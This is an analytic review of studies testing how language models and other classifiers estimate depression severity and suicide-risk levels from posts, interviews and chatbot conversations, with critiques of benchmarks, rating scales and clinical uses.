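Models also have difficulty judging intent. In Patil and colleagues' test, Claude and GPT often confused levels 3 and 4, which differ in whether the person has some intention of acting. Writers seldom state their intent directly, so the model has to infer it from their tone. This error matters more than most because the screener's high-risk band begins at level 4.

In CRADLE Bench, models have similar trouble telling passive from active ideation. Experts labeled one writer's hope to die in their sleep as passive, but GPT-5 labeled it active and Claude gave it both labels. The experts' label matches the Columbia scale, which puts a wish not to wake up at level 1. Gemini instead labeled too many posts as ongoing passive ideation. It found 95% of the posts that had it, but more than a quarter of the posts it gave that label did not.

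In Patil and colleagues' test, Gemini and Llama often confused levels 5 (a suicide plan) and 6 (a suicidal act). Mistaking one for the other could hide a current plan or a past attempt.

Some systems overestimate risk and others underestimate it. OpenAI's moderation scores were too high on the Reddit posts. The weighted version placed 69 of the 123 behavior posts and 21 of the 54 ideation posts at the attempt level. If every such post alerted a moderator, the moderator might soon stop taking the alerts seriously.

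Prompted models often rated the most serious posts too low. GPT-4o's F1 for high-risk posts was lower than it would have been if it had labeled every post high-risk, which is possible only if it rated some high-risk posts too low. Krishnan and colleagues also told Gemini to choose the higher level whenever it was unsure. This improved all its scores, including kappa, which rose from 0.652 to 0.675, but Gemini still recognized only 94 of the 212 attempt posts and rated the rest too low. The specialized models in Xiong and colleagues' test also tended to underestimate risk, as Mixtral did with the crisis chats. In Chen's depression tests, by contrast, models with direct prompts mostly rated posts too high.

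The prompt may explain some of Gemini's low ratings. Kim's attempt level includes past attempts, but the prompt's only example of an attempt is one in progress. A model could reasonably give a lower level to someone who attempted suicide years ago. Krishnan and colleagues could check this by counting how many of the 118 missed posts describe only an old attempt. Missing the other posts would be more worrying, because their writers may be in danger now.

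## Do model ratings match a clinical assessment of the same person?

Some studies compare a model's ratings with a score from the person or an interviewer, rather than with an annotator's label. In these studies, models separate people above and below a cut-off fairly well but often assign the wrong severity band. Some of the best results come from interviews in which someone had already asked about every symptom.

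### When an interviewer asks about every symptom

*LLAMADRS* (Kebe, Girard and colleagues) used 541 interviews with 277 adults in inpatient psychiatric care. Trained research assistants spent about half an hour on each interview and scored the ten MADRS items from 0 to 6. Before rating patients alone, they had to reach a kappa of at least 0.80 on the items in separate practice data.

Twenty-five open models then scored the transcripts. For each item, a model received the item's definition, descriptions of the severity levels, some rated examples and the part of the interview about that symptom. A program added up the ten scores. In a second test, the model read the whole interview and gave a total directly. For six of the models, the table shows the average error on the 60-point scale and the F1 for recognizing patients who scored 20 or more, the start of the moderate range.

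| Model | Error, items added up | Error, total given directly | F1 at 20 points, items added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.61 | 6.09 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 3.68 | 7.60 | 0.87 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.70 | 5.75 | 0.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3.80 | 5.53 | 0.87 |
| QwQ 32B | 4.03 | 21.09 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.30 | 13.71 | 0.81 |

These are good results. Calling every patient moderate or severe would give an F1 of only 0.66, because about half of the patients scored 20 or more.

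Adding up the item ratings worked better than asking for a total directly, partly because errors on different items canceled out. Qwen 2.5 14B was off by an average of 0.78 points per item, which would add up to 7.8 points if every error went in the same direction, but its summed totals were off by only 3.61. Missing answers also made the direct totals look worse. Kebe and colleagues counted each missing total as a 60-point error, and QwQ gave no usable total for about 35 interviews, which accounts for roughly four points of its 21-point average error.

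Kebe and colleagues call an average error below six points "clinically acceptable", using a threshold from research on how much change in a patient's score matters. But an average below six can include many larger errors, and the models made larger errors when symptoms were more severe. Even a small error can change the severity category. A patient who scores 18 on this scale has mild depression, but a rating of 22 would classify it as moderate.

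When Kebe and colleagues removed the definitions and examples from the prompt, one model's average item error rose from 0.88 to 1.15. The error rose less, from 0.89 to 0.97, for a version of the same model that reasoned before answering.

### Symptoms that a transcript can and can't show

Some symptoms were much easier to score than others. The table gives the range of average errors for Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen 3 235B, three of the strongest models.

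| MADRS item | Average error (0–6 scale) |
|---|---|
| Reduced appetite | 0.40–0.50 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.58–0.64 |
| Pessimistic thoughts | 0.65–0.66 |
| Inner tension | 0.66–0.76 |
| Lassitude (difficulty getting started) | 0.71–0.75 |
| Inability to feel | 0.76–0.89 |
| Reported sadness | 0.77–0.89 |
| Trouble concentrating | 0.80–0.88 |
| Reduced sleep | 0.83–0.93 |
| Apparent sadness | 0.94–1.06 |

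Apparent sadness is hard to rate from a transcript, which leaves out the patient's face, posture and voice. The interviewers asked patients what other people had noticed, but a patient's answer is a poor substitute for observing the patient directly.

Kebe and colleagues conclude that concrete symptoms are easier to score than feelings, which fits their results for appetite but not for sleep. They also write that the error for appetite was below 0.6 for every model, but in their results it reaches 1.72 for the smallest model.

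A low average error can also mean that few patients had the symptom, since a model that always answers 0 is right about everyone without it. Kebe and colleagues therefore ran a statistical analysis that accounted for symptom severity. In that analysis, inner tension was the easiest item to rate, followed by appetite and suicidal thoughts, while inability to feel and apparent sadness were the hardest. The result for suicidal thoughts is encouraging, but an average error of 0.6 doesn't show how often a model missed a patient with a suicide plan.

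All these scores depend on an interviewer having asked about each symptom. Tieleman and colleagues point out that text from a clinical assessment usually already has a rating, so the model's estimate mostly duplicates it. Such a model could still help check human raters or score old recordings.

### When the questions give away the answer

Merzougui and colleagues used the DAIC-WOZ interviews and their PHQ-8 scores to compare models given only instructions with models they trained on some of the interviews. The table shows average error on the 24-point scale and macro F1 for two groups (below 10, and 10 or more) and for the five severity bands.

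| Model and method | Error in points | Macro F1, two groups | Macro F1, five bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, instructions only | 3.47 | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| Mistral 7B, instructions only | 3.45 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chain-of-thought | 2.89 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 3.74 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

Each of the first three rows has the best result in one column, so which model is best depends on the metric. Gemini was best at separating the two groups but put fewer than half of the participants in the right band. Merzougui and colleagues found that models had particular trouble with absent or mild symptoms.

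Fine-tuning probably did poorly because the standard training set has only 107 interviews. The test set is even smaller, with 47. Gemini's accuracy of 85% for the two groups means it classified 40 of the 47 people correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 93%. Small differences between models on this test therefore mean little. Merzougui and colleagues also warn that the models may have seen the interviews during their original training.

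In 2024, Burdisso and colleagues described a more serious flaw in DAIC-WOZ. The operators who controlled the animated interviewer chose follow-up questions to suit the participant. For example, someone who reported a past diagnosis of depression might be asked "How long ago were you diagnosed?" A classifier can learn to predict a high PHQ-8 score from this question and ignore everything the participant says.

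Burdisso and colleagues trained some classifiers on the interviewer's questions and others on the participants' answers. The classifiers trained on questions concentrated on the part of the interview about past mental health problems, while those trained on answers used evidence from the whole conversation. By deliberately exploiting the questions, Burdisso and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.90, then the highest text-only result on this dataset.

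People with a past diagnosis are more likely to be depressed now, so the shortcut works on this dataset. But a classifier that relies on it would overrate depression in people who have recovered and miss it in people who are depressed for the first time. It would also fail where nobody asks these questions.

A language model that receives only instructions hasn't learned the shortcut from the labels, but it can still infer a diagnosis from the follow-up question if the transcript includes it. Researchers could delete the interviewer's lines, but an answer such as "yes, about a year" would then be hard to interpret. A better test would keep the questions that every participant heard and delete the ones that depended on earlier answers.

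### Conversations with a chatbot

Tieleman and colleagues used a fine-tuned version of Qwen 3.5 27B to estimate people's PHQ-9 scores from their first week of conversations with the chatbot Ash. These conversations were not collected for an assessment. Of the 3,953 users, 82% scored 10 or more.

Because so few users had low scores, Tieleman and colleagues added 2,413 users who hadn't completed the questionnaire to the training data. Claude Opus 4.6 estimated scores for some of these users, and the researchers kept only its estimates below 10. Earlier versions of the fine-tuned model estimated scores for the rest. The final system averaged two models' predictions.

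On 422 held-out users, the average error was 3.98 points out of 27, and the correlation with the real scores was 0.67. Guessing the median score of 16 for everyone would give an average error of roughly five points, so the conversations added some information, but only a limited amount. The next table shows how often the system chose the right band.

| Band from the questionnaire | Users | Right band | One band off | Further off |
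|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 29 | 1 | 18 | 10 |
| Mild | 54 | 31 | 18 | 5 |
| Moderate | 92 | 46 | 36 | 10 |
| Moderately severe | 120 | 54 | 59 | 7 |
| Severe | 127 | 51 | 56 | 20 |
| **All** | **422** | **183** | **187** | **52** |

The system chose the right band for 43% of users, and the quadratic weighted kappa calculated from the counts is about 0.61. Its estimates were too close to the middle of the scale. It correctly classified only one of the 29 users with minimal symptoms, and it put 20 of the 127 with severe symptoms at least two bands too low.

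At the cut-off of 10, the system flagged 92% of the users who had scored 10 or more, but also 36% of those who had scored lower. The false alarms matter little among Ash users, because most of them score above the cut-off. If the error rates were the same in a group of 1,000 people, 100 of whom would score 10 or more, the system would flag 92 of those 100 and 324 of the other 900, so fewer than a quarter of its alerts would be correct.

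Tieleman and colleagues write that their results support monitoring depression without questionnaires. The study didn't test whether the system can follow a change in one person, so it is weaker evidence for monitoring than for a single estimate of severity. The researchers acknowledge that a five-point change on the PHQ-9 is generally considered meaningful, and five points is only slightly more than the system's average error. They call for testing whether the system can track changes within users before anyone deploys alerts.

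Some of the error may come from timing. The questionnaire covers the two weeks before the first conversation, but the messages come from the week after it, when people may feel different.

The system also read the chatbot's side of each conversation, which raises the same concern as the interviewer's questions in DAIC-WOZ. If Ash adjusted its replies to the questionnaire answers, the system could have inferred the score from those replies. Training a version on the users' messages alone would show whether it did. An outside group can't easily do this because the conversations and code are private. All the authors work for the company that makes Ash and own shares in it.

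### Unfinished sentences

Psychiatric patients in South Korea often take a sentence completion test, in which they finish sentences such as "Someday I will be...". *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide* (Lho, Park and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025) used the answers of 1,064 patients aged 18 to 39 at a hospital in Seoul. Patients counted as depressed if they scored in the moderate range or above on either of two questionnaires, the BDI-II or the Zung scale. They counted as at risk of suicide if they scored 15 or more on the Beck Scale for Suicidal Ideation, which 882 of them had completed.

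The models read the patients' sentences about themselves, their families, gender roles and other people as four separate texts. Sentences about the self worked best. Using those sentences and no labeled examples, GPT-4o had an AUC of 0.720 for depression and 0.731 for suicide risk. Adding four labeled examples raised the AUC for depression to 0.754.

The best AUC for depression, 0.841, came from a classifier trained on embeddings of the same sentences. Lho and colleagues describe such classifiers as better than the language models overall, but the AUCs aren't comparable because GPT-4o answered only 0 or 1, while the classifier gave graded scores. The AUC for a yes-or-no answer is the average of sensitivity and specificity, whereas the classifier's AUC reflects how it ranked all the patients.

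Most of the difference between the classifier and GPT-4o disappears when their final answers are compared. For depression, the classifier had an accuracy of 82.2% and a macro F1 of 0.737, while GPT-4o had an accuracy of 81.4% and a macro F1 of 0.730. For suicide risk, GPT-4o had a higher macro F1 (0.731) than every trained classifier. Even these comparisons are rough, because the classifiers' results come from only a fifth of the patients.

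GPT-4o's accuracy of 81.4% is only 5.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the model had labeled every patient depressed, since 76% of them were depressed by this definition. The accuracy and AUC together imply that GPT-4o recognized about 90% of the depressed patients but also flagged about 46% of the others.

Lho and colleagues examined two depressed patients whom GPT-4o missed. One had tried to present a positive self-image, and the other had given superficial answers. Psychiatrist Gerard Anmella, commenting on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows the potential of large language models to detect signs* (2025), said that a professional would also struggle with a patient who doesn't open up.

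As one argument for sentence completion, Lho and colleagues suggest that defensive patients may reveal more in unfinished sentences than on a questionnaire, but these two patients revealed more on the questionnaire. The study couldn't confirm the argument because it would have marked a model wrong for detecting depression that a patient revealed in the sentences but hid on the questionnaire.

Anmella also noted that a self-report can't always distinguish a depressive disorder from an expected reaction to something like a breakup. Lho and colleagues similarly say that their results may reflect general distress. Alberto Ortiz Lobo, another psychiatrist who commented, warned against applying the findings to the general population, because every participant was already a psychiatric patient.

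The systematic review *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* describes a study by Shin and colleagues in which a fine-tuned model reached 90% accuracy on diary entries. Tieleman and colleagues report that the study had only 91 users and that the model missed 38% of those who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9. The model's overall accuracy was high because it classified nearly everyone below that cut-off correctly.

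### Adolescents' speech

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Spontaneous Speech-Based Suicide Risk Detection* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry in a competition to identify Chinese adolescents at risk of suicide from recordings, which preserve the voice that a transcript loses. Participants described how they handle extreme distress, read a fable aloud and described a picture of a facial expression. Half of the 500 adolescents in the training and development sets had been assessed as at risk.

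DeepSeek-R1 marked five things as present or absent in the answers about distress: self-harm, conflict with parents or friends, social support, unhealthy ways of coping, and exercise. A classifier that used only these marks was 65% accurate. Classifiers that used the sound of the voice were 60% to 64% accurate, and those that used embeddings of the words were 55% to 61% accurate. Gao and colleagues combined all three kinds of information and won the competition with 74% accuracy on its test set.

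Random guessing would be right half the time. Labeling every girl "at risk" and every boy "not at risk" would have been right for 56% of the adolescents, because girls made up 76% of those at risk and 63% of the others. Some of the word-based classifiers did no better than that. A classifier that uses voice recordings may pick up the speaker's sex without learning anything about suicide risk. Testing boys and girls separately would show how much of the 74% accuracy remains when sex can't help the classifier.

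The result also can't be translated into a level on the Columbia scale, because the label is yes or no and four of the five marks are general risk or protective factors. Knowing that someone has supportive parents or argues with them doesn't establish whether they have thought of suicide or made a plan.

### From online signals to diagnosed patients

Earlier researchers trained classifiers on indirect signs of illness in social media data. In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala and colleagues (2019) tested whether such classifiers work on real patients, using schizophrenia rather than depression as the test case. They compared three signals: affiliation with online accounts about the disorder, self-reported diagnoses, and self-reported diagnoses that experts had checked.

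Classifiers trained on each signal did well on new data of the same kind but poorly on people with a clinical diagnosis. People who announce a diagnosis online may write differently from patients who don't. These classifiers were older, so the drop may be a different size for current language models, but the problem with the signals doesn't depend on the model.

In *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics*, De Duro, Franchino and Stella (2026) had language models play invented people, fill in questionnaires and explain each answer. They trained classifiers on features of those explanations, then tested them on transcripts of 63 depressed patients and 52 people in a control group. The classifiers were right up to 68% of the time, compared with 55% for labeling everyone depressed. De Duro and colleagues say that such artificial data can't replace validation with people.

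A classifier trained on real people's scores can also fail on a new group. Tieleman and colleagues cite a study by Rai and colleagues in which the predictions of a model trained on White participants' Facebook posts correlated at 0.39 with the depression scores of other White participants, but at only 0.13 with those of Black participants.

Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2020), in *Deep neural networks detect suicide risk from textual facebook posts*, avoided the problem of indirect signals by having Facebook users answer the Columbia questions themselves. They counted anyone with at least passive ideation as being at general risk, and anyone with a method, intent or plan as being at high risk. Users' answers correlated with their depression scores at 0.44, so a model that recognized only depression would also appear somewhat able to detect suicide risk. To rule this out, researchers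 would need to test the model on people with similar levels of depression.

### How well clinicians and questionnaires agree

A model cannot be expected to match a clinical diagnosis perfectly, because clinicians themselves disagree. In the DSM-5 field trials (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013), two clinicians separately interviewed the same patient, between four hours and two weeks apart, using the new diagnostic criteria and their normal interviewing style. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.28 for major depressive disorder in adults, compared with 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder.

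A kappa of 0.28 doesn't show that a model is as good as a clinician. The two clinicians heard separate accounts from each patient, and patients may have answered differently the second time. A model that reads a transcript has the same answers as the person who assigned the rating, which makes agreement easier. Agreement between people is also much higher when they train together on a fixed set of questions, as the raters in Kebe and colleagues' study did.

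The fairest comparison would have a second clinician rate the same interviews. Kebe and colleagues had only one rating per interview, so it isn't clear whether a second clinician would have come closer to that rating than the best model, whose error was 3.61 points.

If a questionnaire's errors are random, no measure of the underlying severity can be expected to have a correlation with it higher than the square root of the questionnaire's reliability. Kroenke and colleagues found a reliability of 0.84 for the PHQ-9, which gives a limit of √0.84, or about 0.92. The system that Tieleman and colleagues built reached 0.67. Careless answers may lower the limit for Ash users, but random error in the questionnaire probably explains only part of the gap.

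A model that reproduced every PHQ-9 score exactly would still often be wrong about who has major depression. Negeri and colleagues (2021) combined data from 100 studies that had compared the questionnaire with diagnostic interviews. In the studies whose interviews left room for clinical judgment, a cut-off of 10 had a sensitivity and specificity of 85%. Among 1,000 people, of whom 100 have major depression, the questionnaire and the model would both flag 85 of those 100 and 135 of the others, so only 39% of the people flagged would have the disorder.

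A model's agreement with one questionnaire is also weak evidence that it will agree with another. *The 52 symptoms of major depression* (Fried, 2017) compared the content of seven common depression scales, including the BDI-II, the MADRS and the Hamilton scale. Together they covered 52 symptoms. Forty percent of the symptoms appeared in only one scale, and 12% appeared in all seven. The average overlap between scales was 0.36, where 1 would mean identical content.

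A model could score both the BDI-II and the MADRS correctly and still rate the same person as more severely depressed on the BDI-II. This could happen with someone whose main problems are crying, irritability and harsh self-criticism. The BDI-II has an item for each of these, but the MADRS has none specifically for crying or irritability. Total scores on different scales still tend to rise and fall together, so disagreement between scales is a bigger problem for individuals than for averages. A model's rating should therefore be labelled with the scale it reproduces, such as "estimated MADRS score", instead of "depression severity".

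### The dispute over the Columbia categories

The Columbia scale has a similar problem. In 2012, the US Food and Drug Administration endorsed its categories as the standard for recording suicidal thoughts and behavior in drug trials. Some researchers thought the endorsement came too early. Gutierrez (2011), in *Evaluation of Existing Psychometric Data on the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS)*, had concluded that the scale needed more study before he could recommend it. A 2012 letter to a psychiatric journal, *Initial Validity and Reliability Data on the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, accepted that new data supported the scale's validity, but called the published evidence on agreement between raters limited and inconsistent.

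Giddens, Sheehan and Sheehan (2014) made a more fundamental criticism of the Columbia scale. A person may or may not have passive thoughts, active thoughts, a method, intent and a plan, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The scale has five levels of ideation plus "none", so 26 combinations have no category of their own. For example, there is no separate category for a person who wishes to be dead and has a method and some intent, but no plan and no active thoughts.

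They also criticize the instructions. The form titles the second question "non-specific active suicidal thoughts", which might not fit a patient with a very specific plan. An interviewer who followed the instructions literally would then skip the questions about method, intent and plan.

Giddens and colleagues have a conflict of interest because they are involved in rival scales or related to someone who is. They also give all 26 missing combinations equal weight, although some must be rare. The objection about instructions is harder to dismiss, but how much it matters depends on how interviewers phrase the question. Most patients with a plan would presumably say yes if asked simply whether they have had thoughts of killing themselves.

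*Comparative Validation of the S-STS, the ISST-Plus, and the C-SSRS*, an exploratory study, found that the S-STS and ISST-Plus agreed closely with each other but not with the Columbia scale (C-SSRS) on some kinds of active ideation. The study treats this disagreement as a reason to doubt the Columbia scale. But according to Giddens and colleagues, the S-STS and ISST-Plus both record all 32 combinations, so they might agree because they share a design.

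Youngstrom, Hameed and colleagues (2015), who didn't develop any of the scales, made a larger and more balanced comparison in *Direct Comparison of the Psychometric Properties of Multiple Interview and Patient-Rated Assessments*. They studied 199 psychiatric inpatients. For 92 of them, the same interviewer used both the Columbia scale and the Sheehan Suicidality Tracking Scale on the same day. The table shows how closely the two scales' results for the past month matched.

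| Category | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempt (broad category) | 94% | 0.86 |
| Any suicidal ideation | 92% | 0.51 |
| Passive ideation | 90% | 0.14 |
| Method, no intent or plan | 85% | −0.02 |
| Method and intent, no plan | 71% | 0.15 |
| Method, intent and plan | 68% | 0.37 |
| Interrupted attempt | 75% | 0.33 |

The low kappa for passive ideation is misleading because nearly all of these patients had it. But results on the two scales still differed for about three in ten patients on whether they had a method and intent, with or without a plan.

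Youngstrom and colleagues include an explanation from Kelly Posner, the Columbia scale's lead developer. The Columbia scale can place one person in several categories of ideation, while the Sheehan scale counts only the most severe one that applies. Someone with a method, intent and a plan might therefore count in all four active categories on the Columbia scale but in only one on the Sheehan scale.

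This accounts for many of the differences in the middle categories, which included far more people on the Columbia scale. It doesn't explain the differences in the top category, where anyone with a method, intent and a plan should fall on both scales. 10% of patients were in the top category only on the Columbia scale, and 22% only on the Sheehan scale. The two interviews evidently led to different conclusions about who had a plan they meant to carry out. The questions about plan and intent come in a different order on the two scales, and patients sometimes changed their accounts during an interview.

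Raters who watched videos of the Columbia interviews mostly agreed about the categories of ideation in the past month, with kappas from 0.75 to 1.00. So raters can score the same interview consistently even when another interview leads to a different answer. For attempts in the past month, kappa was about 0.95 in one group of recordings but only 0.52 in another.

The scale's broad distinctions have better support. In *Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (Flores-Kanter, Alesandrini and Alvarado, 2023), 516 adults in Argentina completed a self-report version of the scale online. Their answers fitted a model with three related parts: passive ideation, active ideation and attempts. Hopelessness was more strongly related to both kinds of ideation than to attempts, as the researchers had predicted from a theory of suicide. The study didn't test whether the scale can reliably sort people into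 the finer levels of active ideation.

A language model could match Columbia interviewers exactly and still disagree with the Sheehan interview for a third of inpatients on whether the patient has a method, intent and a plan. Researchers who test a model against the Columbia scale should therefore report its results for any ideation and for attempts separately from its results for the five levels of ideation.

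## What can a suicide risk level be used for?

A service might use a language model's risk level to predict who will attempt suicide, to decide what help a person needs today, or to count how many people are at risk. Each use would need its own evidence, even if the model matched interviewers using the Columbia scale perfectly.

| Use | What the level has to get right | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
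| Predicting a later attempt | Who will attempt suicide within a set period | Follow-up of the same people, with a record of attempts and deaths |
| Choosing a response now | What the person needs today | Agreement with a clinician who has talked to the person, and a trial in which people do better when the level guides their care |
| Counting cases | How many people are at each level | Known error rates in the population being counted, and a method that stays the same over time |

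### Predicting a later attempt

*Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) combined 365 studies from 50 years of research. Known risk factors, such as hopelessness and earlier attempts, predicted later suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths only slightly better than chance, and prediction hadn't improved over that time. Most of the studies tested one factor at a time, so combinations of factors might predict better. The average study lasted nearly ten years, while a clinician usually wants to know about the next few days or weeks.

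Risk categories combine several factors, but they have the same problem. In 2016, Large and colleagues pooled studies that had divided psychiatric patients into high-risk and lower-risk groups. Over about five years, 5.5% of the high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 1.0% of the others. The categories did separate patients by risk, but most high-risk patients did not die by suicide, and 44% of the suicides were in the lower-risk groups.

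Results for the Columbia scale are mixed. In the scale's 2011 validation study, the worst suicidal ideation adolescents had ever had predicted suicide attempts during the study. Mundt and colleagues (2013) found that patients in clinical trials were four to nine times as likely to report suicidal behavior during the trial if they had earlier reported ideation with intent, past suicidal behavior or both.

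*Suicidal ideation is insensitive to suicide risk after emergency department discharge* (Simpson, Goans and colleagues, 2021) examined 92,643 emergency patients who had answered the Columbia screener. Eleven died by suicide within 30 days, and the screener had flagged only two of them. Eleven deaths are too few for a precise estimate. But a scale can identify a group at higher risk and still miss most of the people who die, because some of them deny suicidal thoughts or develop them later.

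In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, tells clinicians not to use scales, or categories of low, medium and high risk, to predict suicide or repeated self-harm or to decide whom to treat or discharge. It tells them to assess instead what the person needs and how to keep the person safe. The same objections apply when a language model assigns the category, even if it agrees perfectly with clinicians.

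### GPT-4 and six clinicians

*Large Language Models Versus Expert Clinicians in Crisis Prediction* (Lee, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with three psychiatrists and three psychologists. GPT-4 and the clinicians predicted whether patients of Brightside, an American online mental health service, would report suicidal thoughts with a specific plan. They based each prediction on what the patient had written at intake about how they were feeling, usually a few sentences. Of the 460 patients, 140 reported a plan at intake, 120 first reported one later (after two months on average), and 200 never reported suicidal thoughts. GPT-4 and the clinicians then made a second prediction using the same text and whether the patient had attempted suicide before.

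| | Sensitivity, plan at intake | Sensitivity, later plan | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, patient's words | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Clinicians' average, patient's words | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4, words and past attempts | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Clinicians' average, words and past attempts | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Past attempts alone | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.93 |

The paper's abstract gives 0.59 for GPT-4, but its table gives 0.84. The correct figure is 0.84, because GPT-4 identified 117 of the 140 patients.

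Lee and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 approached the clinicians on some measures, but it was less accurate than a rule that flagged everyone with a past attempt. The rule classified 71% of patients correctly in both comparisons (last row), while GPT-4 never classified more than 67% correctly.

GPT-4 also used the information about past attempts badly. Adding it raised false alarms from 59 to 98 among the 200 patients without suicidal thoughts, but only 14 of those patients had ever attempted suicide. So at least 25 of the new false alarms were for patients whose text now ended by stating that they had never attempted suicide. The mention of suicide may have triggered these false alarms despite the word "never".

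The study is weak evidence about predicting suicide attempts, because its outcome was an answer on a questionnaire. Of the 120 patients who later reported a plan, 86 had reported some suicidal thoughts on the PHQ-9 at intake, but neither GPT-4 nor the clinicians saw those answers. Asking patients directly would have identified most of this group. Lee and colleagues also left out patients who had suicidal thoughts but never reported a plan, whom a clinician would find hardest to tell apart from those who later make a plan.

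### Deciding what a person needs now

A risk level may be useful for deciding who needs help now, even if it doesn't predict who will attempt suicide. For example, someone who has a plan and intends to carry it out needs help today. Krishnan and colleagues defend their four levels this way, arguing that a system without levels must either treat every disclosure as an emergency or give everyone the same milder response, which could be inadequate for a person in immediate danger. They also acknowledge that risk can change quickly, for example after a bereavement or when someone is drunk.

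The reply works better when a level is used to give someone more help than when it is used to give someone less. A clinician who sends a patient home with an appointment for next week is predicting that the patient will be safe until then. NICE's advice not to use risk categories to decide whom to treat or discharge covers this case. A high level can therefore justify an urgent response, but a low one isn't a good enough reason to withhold care.

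A level also leaves out much of what a clinician needs to know to choose a response. For example, two people who have thought of a method and have some intention of acting, but no specific plan, are at the same level on the Columbia scale. Suppose one lives with a partner and has the means at home, while the other lives alone and has stopped answering the phone. The first urgently needs help limiting access to the means, and the second needs someone to be with them.

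A convincing test would randomly assign crisis services to use or ignore a model's risk levels and compare what happened to the people they served. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) ran a much simpler test of whether labels improve a chatbot's replies. They gave eight models posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm from three datasets. Some prompts also included labels describing the post, a response protocol the team had developed with clinicians, or both. Another language model checked each reply for 29 possible problems, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving inaccurate information.

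Labels alone didn't make the replies safer. On the Reddit posts, the share of replies with at least one problem rose significantly for four of the eight models and fell significantly for none. For GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 39% to 57%. The protocol alone significantly reduced problems in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. With both the labels and the protocol, problems fell in all 24 combinations, to between 2% and 7% of replies.

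These labels were themes such as loneliness, or a tag for self-harm, so a severity level might be more useful. The protocol also described what a good reply should contain, which probably helped the models meet the judge's criteria. Even so, the results suggest that a correct label helps a chatbot little if it has no instructions for responding to it.

### Recognizing risk and responding to it

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, TIME, October 2026) reports on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer people to help. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern in detail. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm and listed what a good reply to each should do. Three language models then judged the replies of 25 chatbots against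 these lists.

In 35.3% of the conversations where a chatbot fully recognized the crisis, it missed at least one action that the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular crisis service. The figure was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed action and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help, though in some of them the final reply no longer mentioned it.

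The chatbots also did little better when the situation was more urgent. They met about 70% of the weighted criteria when the user was planning self-harm and 72% when the user was already acting. All these scores call for some caution, because longer replies tended to score higher and the criteria assume American crisis services.

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots usually recognized signs of suicide risk but often didn't ask about it. To validate VERA-MH, an automated safety test for chatbots, they had language models play users at various levels of risk in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians rated each conversation. The chatbot failed to recognize signs of risk in only 1.5% of the ratings, but in 53.3% it failed to ask whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently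 safe.

A chatbot that doesn't ask about suicidal intent and plans has to guess them from what the user mentions, as an annotator does with a forum post. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, cite research in which asking about suicide in clinical settings did not cause suicidal thoughts and may have reduced them. Fear of giving someone the idea is therefore not a good reason to avoid the question.

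The clinicians in the VERA-MH study agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha 0.77), and the automated judge agreed with their consensus at 0.81. But when two clinicians disagreed about a reply, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The 1.5% figure may also be too optimistic, because simulated users were as open or guarded as the researchers intended in only about a third of the ratings, and real people may hide more. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests by the company Mpathic in which chatbots handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases.

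### Counting people at risk

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or about 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The percentages differ because one counts people and the other counts messages, and because their definitions differ.

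A count can be accurate even if many individual classifications are wrong, as long as missed cases and false alarms are about equal in number. This balance is hard to achieve for rare events. Suppose 0.15% of users are at risk and a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It would flag 1.13% of all users, more than seven times the true share.

Researchers who know the classifier's error rates can correct the count:

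true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, this gives (0.01134 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or about 0.15%. If the researchers instead assumed a specificity of 98.9%, they would get 0.04%, and at 99.1% they would get 0.26%. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the specificity can therefore make suicidal planning look about a quarter as common as it is, or nearly twice as common.

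OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its numbers a lot, but it doesn't give the error rates needed to correct them. The company also expects its definitions and methods to change, so a rise from one year to the next might not mean that more users are suicidal. The estimate is best read as evidence that a very large number of people discuss suicide with ChatGPT. It can't include suicidal users who never mention suicide in their chats.

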